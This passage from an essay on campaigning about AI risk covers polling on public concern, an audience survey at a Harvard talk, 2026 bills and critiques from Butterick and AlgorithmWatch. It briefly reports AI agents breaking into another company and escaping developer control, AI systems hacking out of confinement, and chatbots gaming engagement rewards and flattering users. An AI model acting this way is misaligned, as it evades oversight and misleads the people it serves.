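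About 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, according to the paper's summary of several polls, including Seismic's. Roughly the same share worry about jobs and relationships. The surveys don't show that more people worry about jobs and children than about losing control, so the case for leading with those topics rests on what makes people act.

To find likely supporters, Seismic asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. It used a statistical model to sort them into 20 groups, then chose five whose members were unusually concerned about AI, or thought their jobs were exposed to it, and who were also inclined to take political action. The paper concentrates on two of these. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people across the five countries, use AI heavily and fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", about 31.2 million, worry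 more about AI's effects on society, including AI decision-making in war (57%) and in politics (54%).

Seismic didn't set out to study the quiet failures, but its findings about both groups are relevant to them. The urbanites are more willing than average to let AI manage their money or mentor their children, so the people most ready to campaign about AI may also risk relying on it too much. The World Guardians' worry about AI in politics is close to a fear of gradual disempowerment.

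### From a narrow law to a broad one

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to go beyond jobs and children. They hope that public anger about everyday harms will produce rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. A law that responds to deaths linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could then use the same powers and expertise on more dangerous systems. The paper compares this to environmental policy, which grew out of separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy.

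If this works, concern about present harms will help the campaign against extinction rather than crowd it out. But the researchers warn that politicians might settle for a shallow measure, such as an age limit on chatbots, and that the public might then lose interest.

The laws passed since then support both the hope and the warning. Most state laws on companion chatbots require only measures such as reminders that the user is talking to a machine, though California also requires independent audits. Illinois passed its audit requirement for the most capable AI models in a separate bill, so that requirement isn't evidence that concern about chatbots had spread to catastrophic risk. Better evidence would be a regulator that began by auditing companion chatbots and later used the same staff and powers to examine one of the most capable models.

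### Saying that everyone could die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares chose the opposite strategy in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stating their fear in the title. Campaigners who start with extinction don't have to shift people's attention from chatbots later, or explain why they began with something else. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the title as an example of a message that catches people's attention but then makes most of them defensive.

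The Harvard event in March 2026 gives some evidence about how an audience responds. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then took part in a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, followed by questions from the audience. The 20-point jump in the median estimate of the risk exaggerates the change, because people chose from broad ranges. The average rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

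| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If reminders of death made people reject the message, some newcomers should have lowered their estimates, but none did. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers. The small fall in the experts' estimates comes from only two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have found the counterarguments more persuasive. The event doesn't show whether the blunt talk or the balanced discussion changed people's minds.

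The audience was self-selected, and 93% of it already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so its answers are weak evidence about the public. Only about half of the attendees answered both surveys. Some may have given higher numbers because they had just heard Soares argue for them, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also helped write the study of the talk.

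Participants in the experiment by Hou and colleagues had not chosen to read about catastrophe, but a few pages of warnings strongly worsened their opinion of AI's effect on society. This is evidence against the idea that most people ignore such messages. Neither study measured whether anyone then signed a petition or joined a campaign, which was the subject of the Seismic test.

### What the autumn of 2026 did to Seismic's conclusion

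Seismic's researchers wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings had failed to mobilise the public, and that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Less than a year later, Jacob Coxon's warning spread widely, Sanders and Casar proposed banning superintelligence, and most people in Politico's poll took the danger of extinction seriously. The claim that most people can't engage with warnings of extinction is no longer credible.

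It is less clear whether the warnings mobilised people. Poll results and bills are weak evidence of this, since agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds and a bill needs only a sponsor. Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that donations to campaign groups and the groups' membership numbers would better measure lasting engagement. Those figures for the winter of 2026 would show whether people who read Coxon's thread acted on it.

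The theory behind Seismic's advice may still explain why the 2026 warnings spread when earlier ones had not, since three things had made an abstract danger more concrete. By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so people no longer had to imagine an AI that escaped its developers' control. Coxon had given up a job at a leading company, which made a better story than signing a statement. And many Americans were already angry about data centres near their homes.

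Seismic's ranking may also still hold. In the polls that made people choose, human misuse and economic disruption each worried more people than uncontrolled AI did. Extinction can alarm much of the public without being most people's chief concern. Repeating the October 2025 test with the same 18 messages would show whether extinction still ranks last.

The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick had a different complaint about the September warnings. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, argued on 12 September that science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't point to realistic policy changes. He thought it plausible that AI systems would hack their way out of confinement, and noted that this was already happening. But he had long considered a catastrophe from failed alignment much more likely than one from a malignant machine. Butterick represents plaintiffs in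 eight copyright lawsuits over AI, so he already opposes the companies.

The Sanders and Casar bill was detailed, but its focus on superintelligence supports Butterick's complaint in another way. A company could comply with the ban and still sell an assistant that flatters its users, and a government could still rely on faulty software to collect debts.

### Whether the two agendas can join

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, accepts that both present and long-term risks matter but rejects the way many people compare them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that long-term safety research and accountability work could in theory inform each other. They think that exchange stops when funders and philosophers adopt a strong form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present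 decisions.

Loi and colleagues' objection is partly mathematical. If a disaster would prevent trillions of future lives, even a 1% chance of it outweighs any harm to people alive today, so human rights violations look unimportant, however serious. They add that the 1% is usually somebody's personal judgement, because nobody can observe repeated AI takeovers the way they can observe repeated coin tosses. They conclude that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while such calculations dominate.

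That goes too far, because someone can prioritize extinction risk without counting future generations. Price's argument is about the eight billion people alive now. If Hubinger's 10 percent figure were right, the expected deaths would number 800 million. AlgorithmWatch can still object that the 10 percent is a guess, so the disagreement is mainly about how far to trust expert judgement on something that has never happened.

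Loi and colleagues also argue that work on present harms can protect people from later catastrophes. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and a weak democracy may fail to cooperate with other countries against an existential threat. They think longtermists neglect this risk because long causal chains are hard to model. Their argument resembles Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, and it gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about biased or unaccountable systems.

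The paper tries to join the two agendas, but it mostly rejects one side's methods. Its alternative is work that AlgorithmWatch already does, such as assessing how AI affects basic rights and investigating data centres and the conditions of workers who train AI. In one project, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation failed to recognise and protect regional candidates in Germany. This work bears directly on over-reliance, because a voter may trust what a chatbot says about a candidate. The paper also calls on governments to provide "robust guardrails" against uncertain future risks, but it doesn't explain what they would be or how a government should divide its budget between the two agendas.

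### What a concrete message brings into view

Seismic's test showed that messages about jobs and children did better than messages about extinction. Its six themes did not include over-reliance, specification gaming or gradual disempowerment, so the test provides little evidence about how messages on those failures would do.

Some messages about jobs and children do describe part of a quiet failure. Trippenbach and colleagues blame some of the damage from chatbots on companies that optimise them to keep people engaged. This is specification gaming if the company wanted a helpful assistant but rewarded long conversations. A child who confides in a chatbot and follows its advice is relying on it too much. Losing paid work is an early step towards gradual disempowerment.

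Campaigns can end up replacing one vivid story with another. A parent who hears about a child's death may remember a wicked chatbot or a greedy company, but not learn why the system behaved as it did. The natural response is to keep children away from chatbots, which doesn't help adults or a hospital whose AI system has a badly chosen target. Someone who hears that AI will take jobs may ask for retraining or a tax on AI companies. Either might help people who lose work, but neither guarantees that a government will keep listening to people it no longer depends on.

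The Seismic paper advises campaigners to use striking stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". Campaigners who followed this advice would be what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs.

Campaigners could write equally concrete messages about the quiet failures. A message about over-reliance might read, "The computer missed the tumour, and your doctor had stopped checking," and one about specification gaming, "Your chatbot agrees with you because agreement got it better ratings." Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into a sentence, but a campaigner might ask, "If the government no longer needs your work or your taxes, why would it listen to you?" Researchers could test messages like these alongside Seismic's original 18, then ask people to explain in their own words what had gone wrong and what should change. The answers would show whether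 people had understood the failure or only found someone new to blame.
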